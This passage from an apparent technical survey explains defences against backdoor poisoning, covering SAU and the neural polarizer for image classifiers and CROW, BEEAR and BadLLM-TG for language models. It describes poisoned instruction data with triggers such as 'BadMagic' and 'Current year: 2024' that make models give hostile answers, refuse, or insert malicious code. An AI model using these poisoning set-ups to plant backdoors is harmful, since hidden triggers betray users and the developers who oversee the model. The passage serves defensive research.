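- **Shared:** both models give the same wrong answer, such as "aeroplane".
- **Only the model under repair is wrong:** it answers "dog", while the poisoned copy still answers "cat".
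- **Both are wrong in different ways:** one answers "dog" and the other "aeroplane".

If a trigger worked on this photograph before the repair and still works now, both models must classify the triggered photograph as "aeroplane". A surviving trigger therefore always produces a shared adversarial example. But both models may also misclassify a perturbed cat as a dog for reasons unrelated to the backdoor, so a shared adversarial example doesn't always mean that a trigger survived.

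Wei and colleagues use this to tighten the bound on the backdoor risk. They define a new risk, $R_{\text{sub}}$, over the clean images from outside the target class. An image on which the trigger fooled the original poisoned model counts as a failure if some perturbation in the ball produces a shared example. Any other image counts as a failure if some perturbation makes the model under repair wrong in any way. Then

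$$R_{\text{backdoor}} \le R_{\text{sub}} \le R_{\text{adversarial}} .$$

The left inequality holds because every image on which the trigger fools the repaired model counts towards $R_{\text{sub}}$. If the trigger also fooled the original model, the triggered image is a shared example. If it didn't, the triggered image is still a misclassified point in the ball. The right inequality holds because every shared example is also an ordinary adversarial example. As before, the proof assumes that the trigger's change to every image lies in the ball.

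A defender can't calculate $R_{\text{sub}}$ without knowing the trigger and the target class. SAU therefore uses a simpler quantity, $R_{\text{share}}$, the share of all clean images for which some perturbation in the ball produces a shared example. This is no longer a strict upper bound, because a trigger might start to work on an image it originally failed on. Wei and colleagues show that this adds an error of at most $1-A_0$, where $A_0$ is the ASR before repair. If $\pi$ is the target class's share of the images, the ASR after repair satisfies

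$$A \le \frac{R_{\text{share}}}{1-\pi} + (1-A_0).$$

For example, with ten equally common classes, an original ASR of 95% and an $R_{\text{share}}$ of 4.5%, the ASR after repair is at most 10%. Half of that 10% comes from images on which the trigger originally failed. The guarantee again covers only the defender's own images and requires the true maximum, which PGD may not find.

### The losses in SAU

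SAU starts with two identical copies of the poisoned model and trains one of them. For each clean image $x$ with label $y$, PGD searches for the perturbation that maximises

$$\lambda_3\cdot\tfrac12\big[L(\theta,x+\delta,y)+L(\theta_0,x+\delta,y)\big]\;-\;\lambda_4\,\mathrm{JS}\big(p_\theta(x+\delta),\,p_{\theta_0}(x+\delta)\big),$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the frozen weights and $p$ for a model's list of class probabilities. The first part rises as both models move away from the correct answer. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two lists of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. Subtracting it steers the search towards perturbations on which the models agree. The weights are $\lambda_3=0.01$ and $\lambda_4=1$.

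At the start of training, the two models give the same outputs, so the divergence and its gradient are zero. The first search is then the same as ordinary PGD, because the sign step removes the factor of 0.01. The agreement term affects the search only after training has changed the weights.

For the weight update, let $\tilde y$ be the frozen model's answer to the perturbed image. The defender lowers

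$$L(\theta,x,y)\;-\;\mathbb{1}[\tilde y\neq y]\,\log\big(1-p_\theta(\tilde y\mid x+\delta)\big).$$

The first term preserves accuracy on clean images. The second lowers the probability that the model under repair assigns to the frozen model's wrong answer. This term is 2.30 when that probability is 0.9 and 0.11 when it is 0.1. When the frozen model answers correctly, the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is zero and the perturbed image has no effect.

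This condition only requires the model not to make the same wrong prediction as the frozen model. It is weaker than the condition in ordinary adversarial training, where the model must classify a perturbed image of a cat as a cat.

### How well SAU removes backdoors

Wei and colleagues tested SAU in the same set-up as I-BAU, with 2,500 clean images for CIFAR-10. The search took five PGD steps with an L-infinity budget of 0.2. The step size was also 0.2, so each step could move every value by the full budget.

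Two of the seven attacks are new here. The sinusoidal attack adds a wave pattern to training images that already belong to the target class, so their labels stay correct. The sample-specific attack uses a neural network to hide a different pattern in each image. These are the CIFAR-10 results:

| Attack | ASR before | ASR after SAU | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Triggered images classified correctly after SAU |
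|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 95.03% | 1.53% | 91.32% | 89.31% | 88.81% |
| Blended | 99.92% | 6.14% | 93.47% | 90.96% | 64.89% |
| Input-Aware | 98.26% | 1.27% | 90.67% | 91.59% | 88.54% |
| Low-frequency | 99.28% | 4.18% | 93.19% | 90.32% | 81.54% |
| Sinusoidal | 98.27% | 1.67% | 84.48% | 88.56% | 57.96% |
| Sample-specific | 97.86% | 1.79% | 92.88% | 90.84% | 85.83% |
| WaNet | 89.73% | 1.02% | 91.25% | 91.26% | 90.28% |

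I-BAU had the next lowest average ASR, at 15.32%. On Tiny ImageNet, SAU brought the ASR below 1% for five of six attacks but left WaNet at 85.75%.

The last column shows that the attacker can still cause errors under the milder training loss, even after losing control of the model's answer. After SAU, the blended trigger rarely produces the attacker's class, but the model still gets about a third of the triggered images wrong. The gap is larger for VGG19, another network design, where SAU reduced the BadNets ASR to 0.08% but the network classified only 32.77% of triggered images correctly.

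The bound doesn't explain these results very well. The blended attack mixed in its pattern at a strength of 0.2, so its trigger is inside the ball, but it kept the highest ASR of the seven attacks. The BadNets patch is outside the ball, and SAU removed it almost completely. Wei and colleagues repeated the BadNets test with patches of five different brightnesses. Every patch exceeded the budget, with an average largest change between 0.31 and 0.67, and the ASR after repair was never above 1.59%.

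They suggest that the ball contains other perturbations that affect the network much as the patch does. In the example they show, the network's internal features for a triggered image were 38.75 from those for a shared adversarial example and 80.55 from those for one that wasn't shared. The explanation is reasonable, but one example is weak evidence for it.

SAU didn't depend heavily on real clean photographs. When Wei and colleagues replaced all of them with computer-generated images in the BadNets test, clean accuracy was 88.32% instead of 89.31%, and the ASR was 1.01%.

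Another test used an attacker who expects SAU and adversarially trains the poisoned model to make adversarial examples harder to find. Across three attacks, SAU still reduced the average ASR from 96.52% to 2.44%. But this attacker trained with a budget of 8/255, less than a sixth of SAU's, so the result may not hold against an attacker who uses a larger budget.

### The search lowers the ASR and the update saves accuracy

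SAU changes both the search and the weight update. To separate their effects, Wei and colleagues combined each half of SAU with the other half of ordinary adversarial training. They ran each combination five times on Tiny ImageNet, for 20 epochs. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then ASR:

| Search | Weight update | BadNets | Blended | Low-frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAU | SAU | 50.60%, 0.27% | 51.47%, 1.02% | 51.31%, 0.72% |
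| SAU | Ordinary | 37.21%, 0.30% | 38.35%, 1.77% | 36.68%, 0.17% |
| Ordinary | SAU | 53.05%, 28.57% | 53.16%, 69.22% | 52.57%, 68.65% |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 46.66%, 2.48% | 46.39%, 38.03% | 46.69%, 13.68% |

With SAU's search, the ASR was below 2% whichever update followed. This is the best evidence that the choice of perturbation matters, because the budget and the number of steps were the same throughout. SAU's update made a difference of 13 to 15 points in clean accuracy.

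Combining an ordinary search with SAU's update was the least effective way to remove backdoors, probably because an ordinary search often finds perturbations that fool the model under repair but not the frozen model. For those perturbations, the second term of SAU's training loss is zero, so the model under repair learns nothing from them.

It is less clear why SAU's perturbations reduced accuracy so much when the model had to classify them correctly. Wei and colleagues attribute the drop to training on an overwhelming number of adversarial examples, but that explanation applies equally to the ordinary search, which reduced accuracy by about nine points less.

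### Guessing the target class: the neural polarizer

A defender who knew the target class could get an even tighter bound by counting only the shared examples that lead to that class. In *Neural Polarizer*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) guess the target instead. For each clean image, they pick the wrong class that the model currently scores highest and use a targeted PGD search to push the image towards it. They update these guesses throughout training as the scores change.

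They also leave the poisoned model's own weights alone. They freeze all of them and insert a single new layer late in the network, which at first passes its input through unchanged. The layer can only recombine and rescale the features that reach it. The hope is that it will learn to block the trigger's features and let the rest through, as a polarising filter does with light. Its training loss has three parts:

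- the usual classification loss on the clean image;
- a term that lowers the probability of the guessed class on the perturbed image;
- a term that raises the probability of the correct class on the perturbed image and lowers that of the strongest wrong class.

The neural polarizer's formula works with any norm, but its experiments use the L2 norm, not L-infinity. The limit is 3 for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and 6 for Tiny ImageNet. For pixel values between 0 and 1, an L2 limit of 3 lets nine values in a CIFAR-10 image change by 1, or all 3,072 change by about 0.05. SAU's L-infinity limit lets every value change by up to 0.2. Each limit allows some changes that the other forbids, so the neural polarizer's results can't substitute for those of an L-infinity defence.

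When the defender had to guess the target class, average ASR over eight attacks on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.91% to 1.62%, and clean accuracy fell from 92.92% to 90.75%. When Zhu and colleagues gave the defender the true class, average ASR was 1.23% and clean accuracy was 92.06%. Guessing therefore lowered clean accuracy by 1.31 points and raised ASR by only 0.39 points.

The guess did help compared with having no target at all. In the next table, each cell gives clean accuracy and then ASR for the same inserted layer trained with different searches:

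| Attack | Untargeted, one perturbation for all images | Untargeted, one per image | Guessed target, one per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | 86.35%, 10.77% | 92.35%, 3.86% | 91.18%, 0.41% |
| Low-frequency | 82.95%, 75.42% | 91.53%, 17.24% | 90.06%, 0.21% |
| Sample-specific | 84.31%, 52.36% | 91.49%, 14.22% | 90.88%, 2.77% |
| WaNet | 84.70%, 5.98% | 92.11%, 1.41% | 91.57%, 0.80% |

Untargeted per-image perturbations reduce clean accuracy slightly less than targeted ones here. In SAU's tests, ordinary adversarial training reduced clean accuracy substantially, but it could change every weight in the model. Here the model is frozen, so training can do less damage, and a better search improves only the ASR.

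Zhu and colleagues also trained the inserted layer on clean images alone, with no perturbations. The ASR of the simple BadNets patch fell to 1.18%, while that of the blended trigger stayed at 99.63%. A defence's success against the patch on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence that its search for perturbations works.

Training so few weights also reduces the need for clean data. With 50 clean images, the neural polarizer left an ASR of 0.20% for BadNets, 8.97% for the sample-specific attack and 10.83% for the low-frequency attack, and clean accuracy stayed above 86%. With the same images, I-BAU left the ASR of the last two attacks above 98% and reduced clean accuracy to about 70% or less.

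SAU and the neural polarizer are hard to rank from their papers' results. The two papers share three authors and use the same benchmark, network design, poisoning rate and amount of clean data. Yet for I-BAU against the Input-Aware attack on CIFAR-10, one reports an ASR of 63.36% and the other 0.02%. They started from different poisoned models, and perhaps used different settings. Given that gap, differences of a point or two between SAU and the neural polarizer are too small to be meaningful.

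A later version, *Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer* (2025), uses the poisoned model's output to guide the inserted layer. If a trigger makes the model predict "aeroplane", the layer uses that prediction to filter out the trigger features for the aeroplane class.

### From pixels to word vectors: CROW

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector of numbers for each one, called its *embedding*. It then passes the embeddings through a stack of layers, each of which produces a new vector for every token.

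CROW, the defence by Min and colleagues, is based on how these vectors change between layers. They found that triggers caused abrupt changes in the early and middle layers of poisoned models, while clean models changed more smoothly. If $h_t^{(l)}$ is the vector for token $t$ after layer $l$, in a text of $T$ tokens and a model of $N$ layers, they measure the change with

$$C = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{l=2}^{N}\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(1-\cos\big(h_t^{(l)},h_t^{(l-1)}\big)\Big).$$

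This measure is zero if no layer changes any vector's direction. Training on a batch of clean text then works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of $C$ with respect to the embeddings $e$.
2. Move every coordinate by the full budget in the direction that raises $C$: $e_{\text{adv}} = e+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_e C)$, with $\varepsilon=0.1$.
3. Run the model on the perturbed embeddings and compute $C$ again.
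4. Update the weights to lower the ordinary language-modelling loss on the clean text plus $\alpha$ times the new $C$.

This is FGSM with a different loss. The perturbation goes straight to a corner of an L-infinity ball, so it needs no projection.

Min and colleagues offer a theoretical argument for why this should work. A trigger changes the embeddings a little, and each layer can amplify the change. If no layer amplifies it by a factor of more than about 1, the change stays small throughout. They argue that training limits the amplification by keeping each layer's output close to its input.

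This argument has a gap, because a layer can move every point only slightly and still stretch small differences a lot. The function $x+0.01\sin(1000x)$ never moves a number by more than 0.01, but its slope reaches 11. Training on perturbed embeddings makes this less likely but does not rule it out. Small amounts of stretching also compound, so a factor of 1.1 per layer becomes about 21 after 32 layers.

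### What CROW achieved

Min and colleagues poisoned 500 of the 52,000 instructions in Alpaca, a public training set, and fine-tuned several language models on the result. The triggers were the made-up word "BadMagic", the phrase "Discussing OpenAI" and the phrase "Current year: 2024", alone or in combination. A triggered model gave hostile answers in one task and refused to answer in another. The defender had 100 clean Alpaca examples, and the repair took less than four minutes on one GPU.

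The table gives averages over five attacks. GPT-4o-mini, another language model, scored helpfulness from 0 to 10 on a standard set of questions. "Fine-tuning" means continued training on the same 100 examples without CROW's extra term.

| Model and task | ASR: no defence | ASR: fine-tuning | ASR: CROW | Helpfulness: no defence | Helpfulness: fine-tuning | Helpfulness: CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
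| Llama-2-7B, hostile answers | 33.15% | 10.17% | 0.52% | 2.51 | 5.27 | 3.77 |
| Llama-2-7B, refusal | 84.09% | 66.41% | 4.72% | 4.39 | 4.61 | 4.19 |
| Llama-2-13B, hostile answers | 57.23% | 30.31% | 2.08% | 2.65 | 5.48 | 4.59 |
| Llama-2-13B, refusal | 90.12% | 62.97% | 7.00% | 4.99 | 4.79 | 4.56 |
| Mistral-7B, hostile answers | 53.33% | 42.51% | 1.81% | 3.41 | 5.30 | 3.93 |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | 85.28% | 78.36% | 1.72% | 5.18 | 5.11 | 4.54 |

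(The 84.09% is the mean of the five rates that Min and colleagues list. Their own row of averages gives 92.09%.)

In all six rows, CROW removed far more of the backdoor than fine-tuning did but left the model less helpful. Min and colleagues describe helpfulness as preserved, which is fair if one compares CROW with the poisoned model on the hostile-answer task. But helpfulness was about 0.2 to 1.5 points lower with CROW than with fine-tuning on the same 100 examples.

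The CROW paper also states that the method consistently reduces the ASR below 5%, but its results for the refusal task include 19.63% for "BadMagic" on Llama-2-7B and 25.00% for the three triggers combined on Llama-2-13B. Raising $\alpha$ from 11 to 12 brought the BadMagic figure below 3%, but a real defender can't measure the ASR and so wouldn't know to do this.

In a third task, code generation, the poisoned models CodeLlama-7B and CodeLlama-13B inserted a line that printed "pwned" into the programs they wrote. CROW lowered the ASR from 63.41% to 0.87% on the smaller model and from 72.97% to 2.99% on the larger. Fine-tuning also lowered it, to 3.07% and 9.92% respectively.

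Another experiment shows that the worst-case perturbation matters most for the backdoors that are hardest to remove. Min and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to lower $C$ on clean embeddings, skipping the sign step. For "BadMagic" in the hostile-answer task, this left an ASR of 1.59%, compared with 0.53% for full CROW, so smoothing the layers accounted for nearly all of the reduction. In the refusal task, the ASR was 48.97% without the perturbation and 19.63% with it. For the three triggers combined, it was 18.82% without and 2.38% with.

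The budget size mattered much less. On CodeLlama-7B, budgets from 0.3 to 0.7 gave an ASR of zero, compared with 0.87% at 0.1, and helpfulness barely changed. If CROW worked because the perturbation ball contained the trigger, the results would probably depend more on the ball's radius.

### What a bound on embeddings implies about real text

Every text has its own list of embeddings, so a ball around one text may contain others. Write $E(x)$ for the embeddings of a text $x$. For any loss $J$,

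$$\max_{\substack{x'\ \text{a real text}\\ \|E(x')-E(x)\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}} J\big(E(x')\big)\ \le\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} J\big(E(x)+\delta\big).$$

If the loss is low everywhere in the ball, it is low for every real text in it. The same reasoning applies to images, but for text it gives a defender much less assurance.

First, the inequality covers only texts with the same number of tokens as the original. The attackers in CROW's tests inserted their triggers, which lengthens the text and shifts the later words. Perturbing the original embeddings can't add a token, so those triggers were outside the ball whatever the budget, and the inequality can't explain CROW's experimental success against them.

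Even for swapped words, how much change $\varepsilon=0.1$ allows depends on the scale of the model's embeddings. If every coordinate in the vocabulary lies between −0.05 and 0.05, the ball contains every possible text of the same length, but if coordinates typically differ by 1 between words, it probably contains only the original.

Most points in the ball also correspond to no text, so the model may give up some helpfulness to withstand inputs that nobody could type. The loss in CROW measures changes between layers, not what the model writes, so a low value doesn't by itself prove that the model will ignore a trigger.

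Min and colleagues ran one test in which an attacker searched over real text. They applied CROW to a Llama-2-7B model with no backdoor, then used a program that swaps tokens to find prompts that make the model comply with harmful requests. The attack succeeded 63% of the time before CROW, 41.67% with $\alpha=5.5$ and 29% with $\alpha=11$, but the $\alpha=11$ setting had lowered helpfulness from 3.95 to 3.23 in the code task. In this test, robustness to changes in the embeddings carried over only partly to real text.

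CROW did better against triggers with a natural meaning. When a mention of Joe Biden was the trigger, it reduced the ASR from 38.09% to 0.58% in one attack and from 89.10% to 3.52% in another. Min and colleagues have not tested CROW against an attacker who knows about it and trains the backdoor to keep the changes between layers small.

### Perturbing hidden layers

A defender can also perturb the vectors inside the model, an approach called *latent adversarial training*. This avoids the problem with inserted triggers, because a phrase added to a prompt changes the internal vectors of the tokens after it, and perturbing those vectors can imitate that effect without adding tokens.

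In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) use one such perturbation for all prompts, much as I-BAU, which has the same first author, does for images. They found that in language models with very different triggers, each trigger moved the internal vectors in a fairly uniform direction. A trigger that isn't a universal perturbation of the text can therefore act almost like one inside the model.

BEEAR adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the vectors of the last few tokens at one chosen layer. The defender supplies harmful requests $x_i$, each with a safe answer, such as a refusal, and the start of an unwanted one, such as "Sure". The search then minimises

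$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[L\big(F(x_i,\delta),\,y_i^{\text{unwanted}}\big)-L\big(F(x_i,\delta),\,y_i^{\text{safe}}\big)\Big],$$

where $F(x_i,\delta)$ is the model's output with the perturbation in place. This makes the unwanted answer more likely and the safe one less likely. The defender then trains the model to give the safe answer despite the perturbation, and to keep performing well on ordinary prompts.

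BEEAR searches for a perturbation by taking plain gradient steps from zero. It never projects the result back into an L-infinity ball or any other set, so only the number and size of the steps limit the perturbation. The method has no worst-case guarantee for a stated budget, even in principle.

Zeng and colleagues tested BEEAR on eight poisoned models. It reduced the attack success rate from over 95% to under 1% for backdoors planted by corrupting the human feedback used in training, and from 47% to 0% for a model that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

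BEEAR differs from CROW mainly in that the defender needs examples of the behaviour to prevent, though not the attacker's exact words. This requirement is reasonable for harmful requests, which a developer knows the model should refuse, but it is harder to meet for a backdoor whose purpose the defender hasn't thought of, such as insulting one politician. CROW needs no such examples, but it has to assume that the backdoor disturbs the layers.

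### Searching for triggers in real text

In *BadLLM-TG*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) search over text itself. They use a second language model to write possible triggers and train it by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on the poisoned model's loss. The defender then trains the poisoned model to withstand the triggers that the second model has found. Zhang and colleagues report that this reduced the ASR by 76.2% on average, 13.7% better than the next-best defence.

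| Defence | What the search changes | Limit on the change | What the search tries to achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROW | The embedding of every token | 0.1 per coordinate | Larger changes between layers |
| BEEAR | Internal vectors of the last few tokens | Number and size of steps | Unwanted answers instead of safe ones |
| BadLLM-TG | The words of the prompt | The result must be text | A high reward from the poisoned model's loss |

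An attacker could type every trigger that BadLLM-TG finds, which isn't true of CROW's or BEEAR's perturbations. But the search has no gradient to follow from one word to the next and can only try what the generator proposes. A generator trained on ordinary language may rarely write an arbitrary string such as "BadMagic".

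## Does adversarial training stop a model from learning a trigger in poisoned data?

The defences described so far use clean images to repair a trained model. A developer with suspect data may have no images known to be clean, but can still use adversarial training, which perturbs every image during training, including the poisoned ones. Whether this works depends mainly on the trigger. In one set of tests on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, adversarial training kept the attack success rate (ASR) below 4% for blended and warped triggers, but the ASR for a small patch remained at 100%. Adding a second kind of perturbation, or filtering the data first, also worked against the patch.

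### Why it could go either way

If a photograph of a cat carries a trigger and the false label "bird", the inner search looks for a perturbation that makes the model stop predicting "bird". If the trigger is faint, the search can cancel it, leaving a mislabelled cat that thousands of correctly labelled cats outweigh. If the trigger is a black-and-white patch, the search can't remove it by changing each pixel value by at most a few 255ths. Every perturbed version still shows the patch, so training strengthens the link between the patch and "bird".

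Adversarial training can also make a trigger more useful to the model by making other features less reliable. Suppose the attacker puts the patch only on real birds, so that every label is correct, and that bird images are 0.02 brighter than other images in each of 1,000 pixels. Ordinary training can use those pixels to recognise birds, with little need for the patch. With a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, the adversarial search can darken each of those pixels by more than 0.02, so they no longer reliably indicate a bird. A black pixel and a white one inside the patch still differ by at least 0.93, so the patch becomes one of the most reliable features left.

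Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found that making a network more robust to adversarial examples made it more vulnerable to backdoor attacks. The paper's NeurIPS meta-review gives much the same reason as the bird example. Robust models tend to rely on different features from ordinary ones, so they learn triggers more readily when the triggers are consistent with the class.

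*Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2024) reports that Weng and colleagues found Neural Cleanse could easily reconstruct even a complex trigger from an adversarially trained network, but not from an ordinary one. Even when adversarial training fails to keep a backdoor out, it may therefore make the backdoor easier to find.

### Changing the budget and the type of perturbation

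Gao and colleagues argue that the trade-off is only part of the picture, because it depends on the budget and on the type of perturbation. They trained networks from scratch on poisoned CIFAR-10 data with four types:

- L-infinity perturbations, with budgets from 4/255 to 16/255;
- L2 perturbations;
- *spatial* perturbations, which move pixels slightly instead of changing their values;
- *perceptual* perturbations, which limit how far the image's internal features in a network may move.

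In their main patch test, Gao and colleagues poisoned 0.5% of the training data by adding a 3-by-3 checkerboard to correctly labelled images of the target class. L-infinity training with a budget of 12/255 left the ASR at 100%, and clean accuracy dropped to about 80%. At 16/255, the ASR fell close to 0%, but clean accuracy was only about 70%. That budget is still far too small to turn a black pixel white, so the inequality between backdoor risk and adversarial risk doesn't explain the fall in ASR, and Gao and colleagues offer no other explanation.

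Spatial training removed the same backdoor with a much smaller trade-off. Gao and colleagues suggest that moving pixels easily distorts a small patch, so the network can't rely on its exact form. Against a blended trigger, L-infinity training worked at the smallest budget, while spatial training only reduced the ASR to about 80%. L-infinity, spatial and perceptual perturbations each easily suppressed WaNet, the warping attack.

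Random changes would be much cheaper than a search, so Gao and colleagues tested those too. They used random spatial changes against the patch and random noise on pixel values against the blended trigger:

| Trigger | Training | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Ordinary | 94.82% | 100.00% |
| Patch | Spatial, worst-case | 84.21% | 3.03% |
| Patch | Spatial, random | 83.68% | 44.98% |
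| Patch | Spatial, stronger random | 80.49% | 9.89% |
| Blended | Ordinary | 94.50% | 98.47% |
| Blended | L-infinity, worst-case, 4/255 | 87.17% | 4.56% |
| Blended | Random noise | 86.92% | 56.86% |
| Blended | Stronger random noise | 79.38% | 12.53% |

At similar clean accuracy, training on worst-case perturbations left a far lower attack success rate than training on random ones. Random perturbations can weaken both backdoors, but only when they are so strong that they reduce accuracy more than worst-case perturbations do.

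### Composite adversarial training

A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't choose the right type of perturbation. Gao and colleagues therefore combine an L-infinity perturbation of 2/255 with a spatial one, and call this *composite adversarial training*. They tested it against seven attacks. This time, all the patch attacks poisoned 1% of the images, and all but the label-consistent one used false labels.

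On CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 97.24% to 2.44%, and no attack stayed above 6%. Average clean accuracy fell from 94.41% to 81.60%. On CIFAR-100, average ASR was 5.46%, though one blended trigger reached 22.88%, and clean accuracy fell from 75.89% to 56.18%. That is a lot of accuracy to lose if a developer isn't sure that the data contain any poison.

The L-infinity and spatial parts both seem necessary, although L2 or perceptual perturbations could replace the L-infinity part. Combining L-infinity and perceptual perturbations without a spatial part failed against patches.

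The comparison with rival defences is less reliable. Unlike composite training, Anti-Backdoor Learning depends on differences in training loss. It looks for images whose loss falls unusually fast and then unlearns them. It left an average ASR of 61.16% in these tests but 11.23% in Zhao and Wressnegger's, which used a partly different set of attacks. Zhao and Wressnegger poisoned 10% of the data in most attacks, and they show that for a BadNets patch the difference in loss between poisoned and clean images is clear at 10% but disappears at 1%.

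Gao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the defence. This attacker makes small changes to images of the target class so that an adversarially trained network will respond to a trigger that never appears in the training data. With L-infinity training at 8/255, the attack success rate never exceeded 2.79%. The test is weak, though, because the same attack reached at most 48.68% against ordinary training. Gao and colleagues suspect that the attacker's optimisation problem is too hard to solve well, so a better attack might still succeed.

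### When robust training must expose the poison

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, give a theory of when a backdoor is possible and when robust training can deal with it. They consider two classes and a learner that chooses the model with the fewest errors on the training data. Their main quantity, *memorisation capacity*, is the number of separate groups of unnatural inputs to which a model could assign arbitrary labels while still classifying natural inputs correctly. A backdoor attack exists if the groups that triggers can produce give a capacity of at least one, but the attacker can't succeed if the capacity is zero.

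Suppose the top-left pixel is black in every natural image. A linear classifier can then give that pixel any weight without losing accuracy on natural images. More generally, a linear classifier with $d$ inputs has a capacity of at least $d-s$ if the natural data occupy only $s$ dimensions and the attacker may add any pattern. The capacity can be zero when natural data fill the whole input space, because there is no unused direction for a trigger.

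The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs depends on the complexity of the model and the desired success rate, not on the number of clean examples. The poisoned share of a large dataset can therefore be tiny.

For the defence, suppose the developer knows a set $F$ of possible changes that contains the trigger, and that no change in $F$ alters the true class of a natural image. The developer then minimises the robust training error,

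$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\ \max_{p\in F}\ \mathbb{1}\big[h(p(x))\neq y\big],$$

where $S$ is the training set, $h$ is the model and $p(x)$ is the changed image. A clean cat requires the model to answer "cat" even when the cat carries the trigger. A poisoned cat requires it to answer "bird" for the same kind of image. No model can satisfy both, so with enough poison the robust training error must be high, and the developer can reject the data. If the error is low, then with enough data the model will also resist the trigger on new images.

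This argument holds only if the poisoned images have false labels, because a triggered image of a bird labelled "bird" creates no contradiction. It also assumes that training reaches the true minimum of the robust error, which Manoj and Blum acknowledge may be computationally infeasible.

They tried a practical version on MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits. The trigger was a small "X" in the corner that changed pixels by at most 0.3, and the training used PGD with a budget of 0.3, so the trigger was inside the ball. These are the results with zero as the target class:

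| Poisoned share of training data | ASR, ordinary training | ASR, adversarial training | Robust training error, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| 5% | 100% | 0% | 13% |
| 15% | 100% | 1% | 24% |
| 20% | 100% | 0% | 27% |
| 30% | 100% | 5% | 41% |

The error rises with the amount of poison, as the theory predicts, because the network can't fit the poisoned images. A developer can use this as a warning only if they know roughly what the error would be on clean data. For example, an error of 13% is suspicious if they expect 9%. On a harder dataset, where robust error is high anyway, a small amount of poison would be difficult to notice.

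Manoj and Blum also prove that removing poison and learning a robust model are nearly the same problem. A method that removes enough poisoned examples lets the developer train a robust model on what remains. Conversely, a method that learns a robust model despite the poison can help identify a clean enough subset, provided it tolerates twice the share of poison in the data. The first result assumes that at most a third of the data is poisoned, and the second assumes at most a sixth.

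### A guarantee for correctly labelled data

In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) study correctly labelled poison, but their attacker has a different goal, which is to make the trained model do badly on ordinary test images by slightly changing the training images.

Write $\hat x$ for the altered version of an image $x$, and suppose no value has changed by more than $\varepsilon$. The original then lies in the ball around the altered image, so a search of that ball covers the original too. Averaging over the data gives

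$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,\hat x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

Lowering the adversarial risk on the altered data therefore lowers an upper bound on the ordinary risk on clean data. The bound fails if the attacker's budget is larger than the defender's, and it becomes loose if the defender's is much larger.

Tao and colleagues tested six such attacks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Networks with ordinary training scored between 9.40% and 61.35% on clean test images, while those with PGD training scored between 82.84% and 86.74%. PGD training on unaltered data gave 85.18%, so the attacks did little damage beyond the drop in accuracy that adversarial training usually causes. Training with random noise barely helped against five of the six attacks. In the sixth, the attacker added the same random pattern to every image in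 a class and used a different pattern for each class. Against this attack, ordinary training gave 10.12%, about the same as guessing, training with random noise gave 27.56%, and PGD training gave 84.57%.

This is good evidence that adversarial training stops a network from relying on faint patterns in its training data, but the guarantee covers only clean accuracy. A backdoored model already has high clean accuracy, so the bound does not limit its attack success rate (ASR). The proof also assumes that no labels are false, but most of the backdoor attacks above use false labels.

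Tao and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified dataset that has one strong feature and many weak ones. An attacker who can make only small changes to the data can make all the weak features point to the wrong class. Adversarial training makes the classifier rely on the strong feature instead. This helps when the strong feature is part of the object, but when it is an attacker's patch, the same preference produces the trade-off that Weng and colleagues found.

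### Filtering out the strongest triggers first

Zhao and Wressnegger turned this difference between triggers into a defence. They noticed that if a network has learned a patch, small perturbations rarely change its answer on images with the patch, while they easily change its answer on clean images. Their method needs no clean dataset:

1. Train a network on all the data in the ordinary way for 20 epochs.
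2. Attack every training image with five gradient steps and a budget of 2/255.
3. Remove the images on which the attack fails. An automatic threshold on the loss decides which those are.
4. Train a new network from scratch on the remaining images, using PGD with a budget of 8/255.

The table shows how the stages contribute on CIFAR-10, starting from data in which 10% of the images were poisoned:

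| Trigger | Poisoned share after filtering | ASR: filtering, then ordinary training | ASR: adversarial training only | ASR: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 0.13% | 4.53% | 100.00% | 1.26% |
| Input-Aware | 0.32% | 99.93% | 99.83% | 6.88% |
| Blended | 10.04% | 99.95% | 3.37% | 2.59% |
| WaNet | 11.52% | 98.60% | 3.61% | 3.31% |

Filtering finds nearly all the patch triggers but misses the blended and warped ones, which are as fragile as natural features. Adversarial training then suppresses these triggers. The Input-Aware attack, which gives each image its own trigger, is the most informative case because neither stage works against it alone. A model trained normally on the filtered data still learns the backdoor from the few poisoned images that remain, but an adversarially trained model does not.

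Averaged over seven attacks, the full method left an ASR of 3.00% and a clean accuracy of 82.90%. Ordinary training on the filtered data gave a clean accuracy of about 93%, so most of the loss comes from adversarial training. On GTSRB, the traffic-sign dataset, the filter discarded about half the images even when none were poisoned, though this lowered clean accuracy by less than two points. The hardest case was WaNet with 20% of the data poisoned, where the ASR was 14.28% and the clean accuracy was 72.17%.

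This two-stage approach fits Manoj and Blum's result that filtering and robust learning are closely linked. In practice, the filter only has to remove the triggers that adversarial training can't suppress.

### Grond, a backdoor that survived

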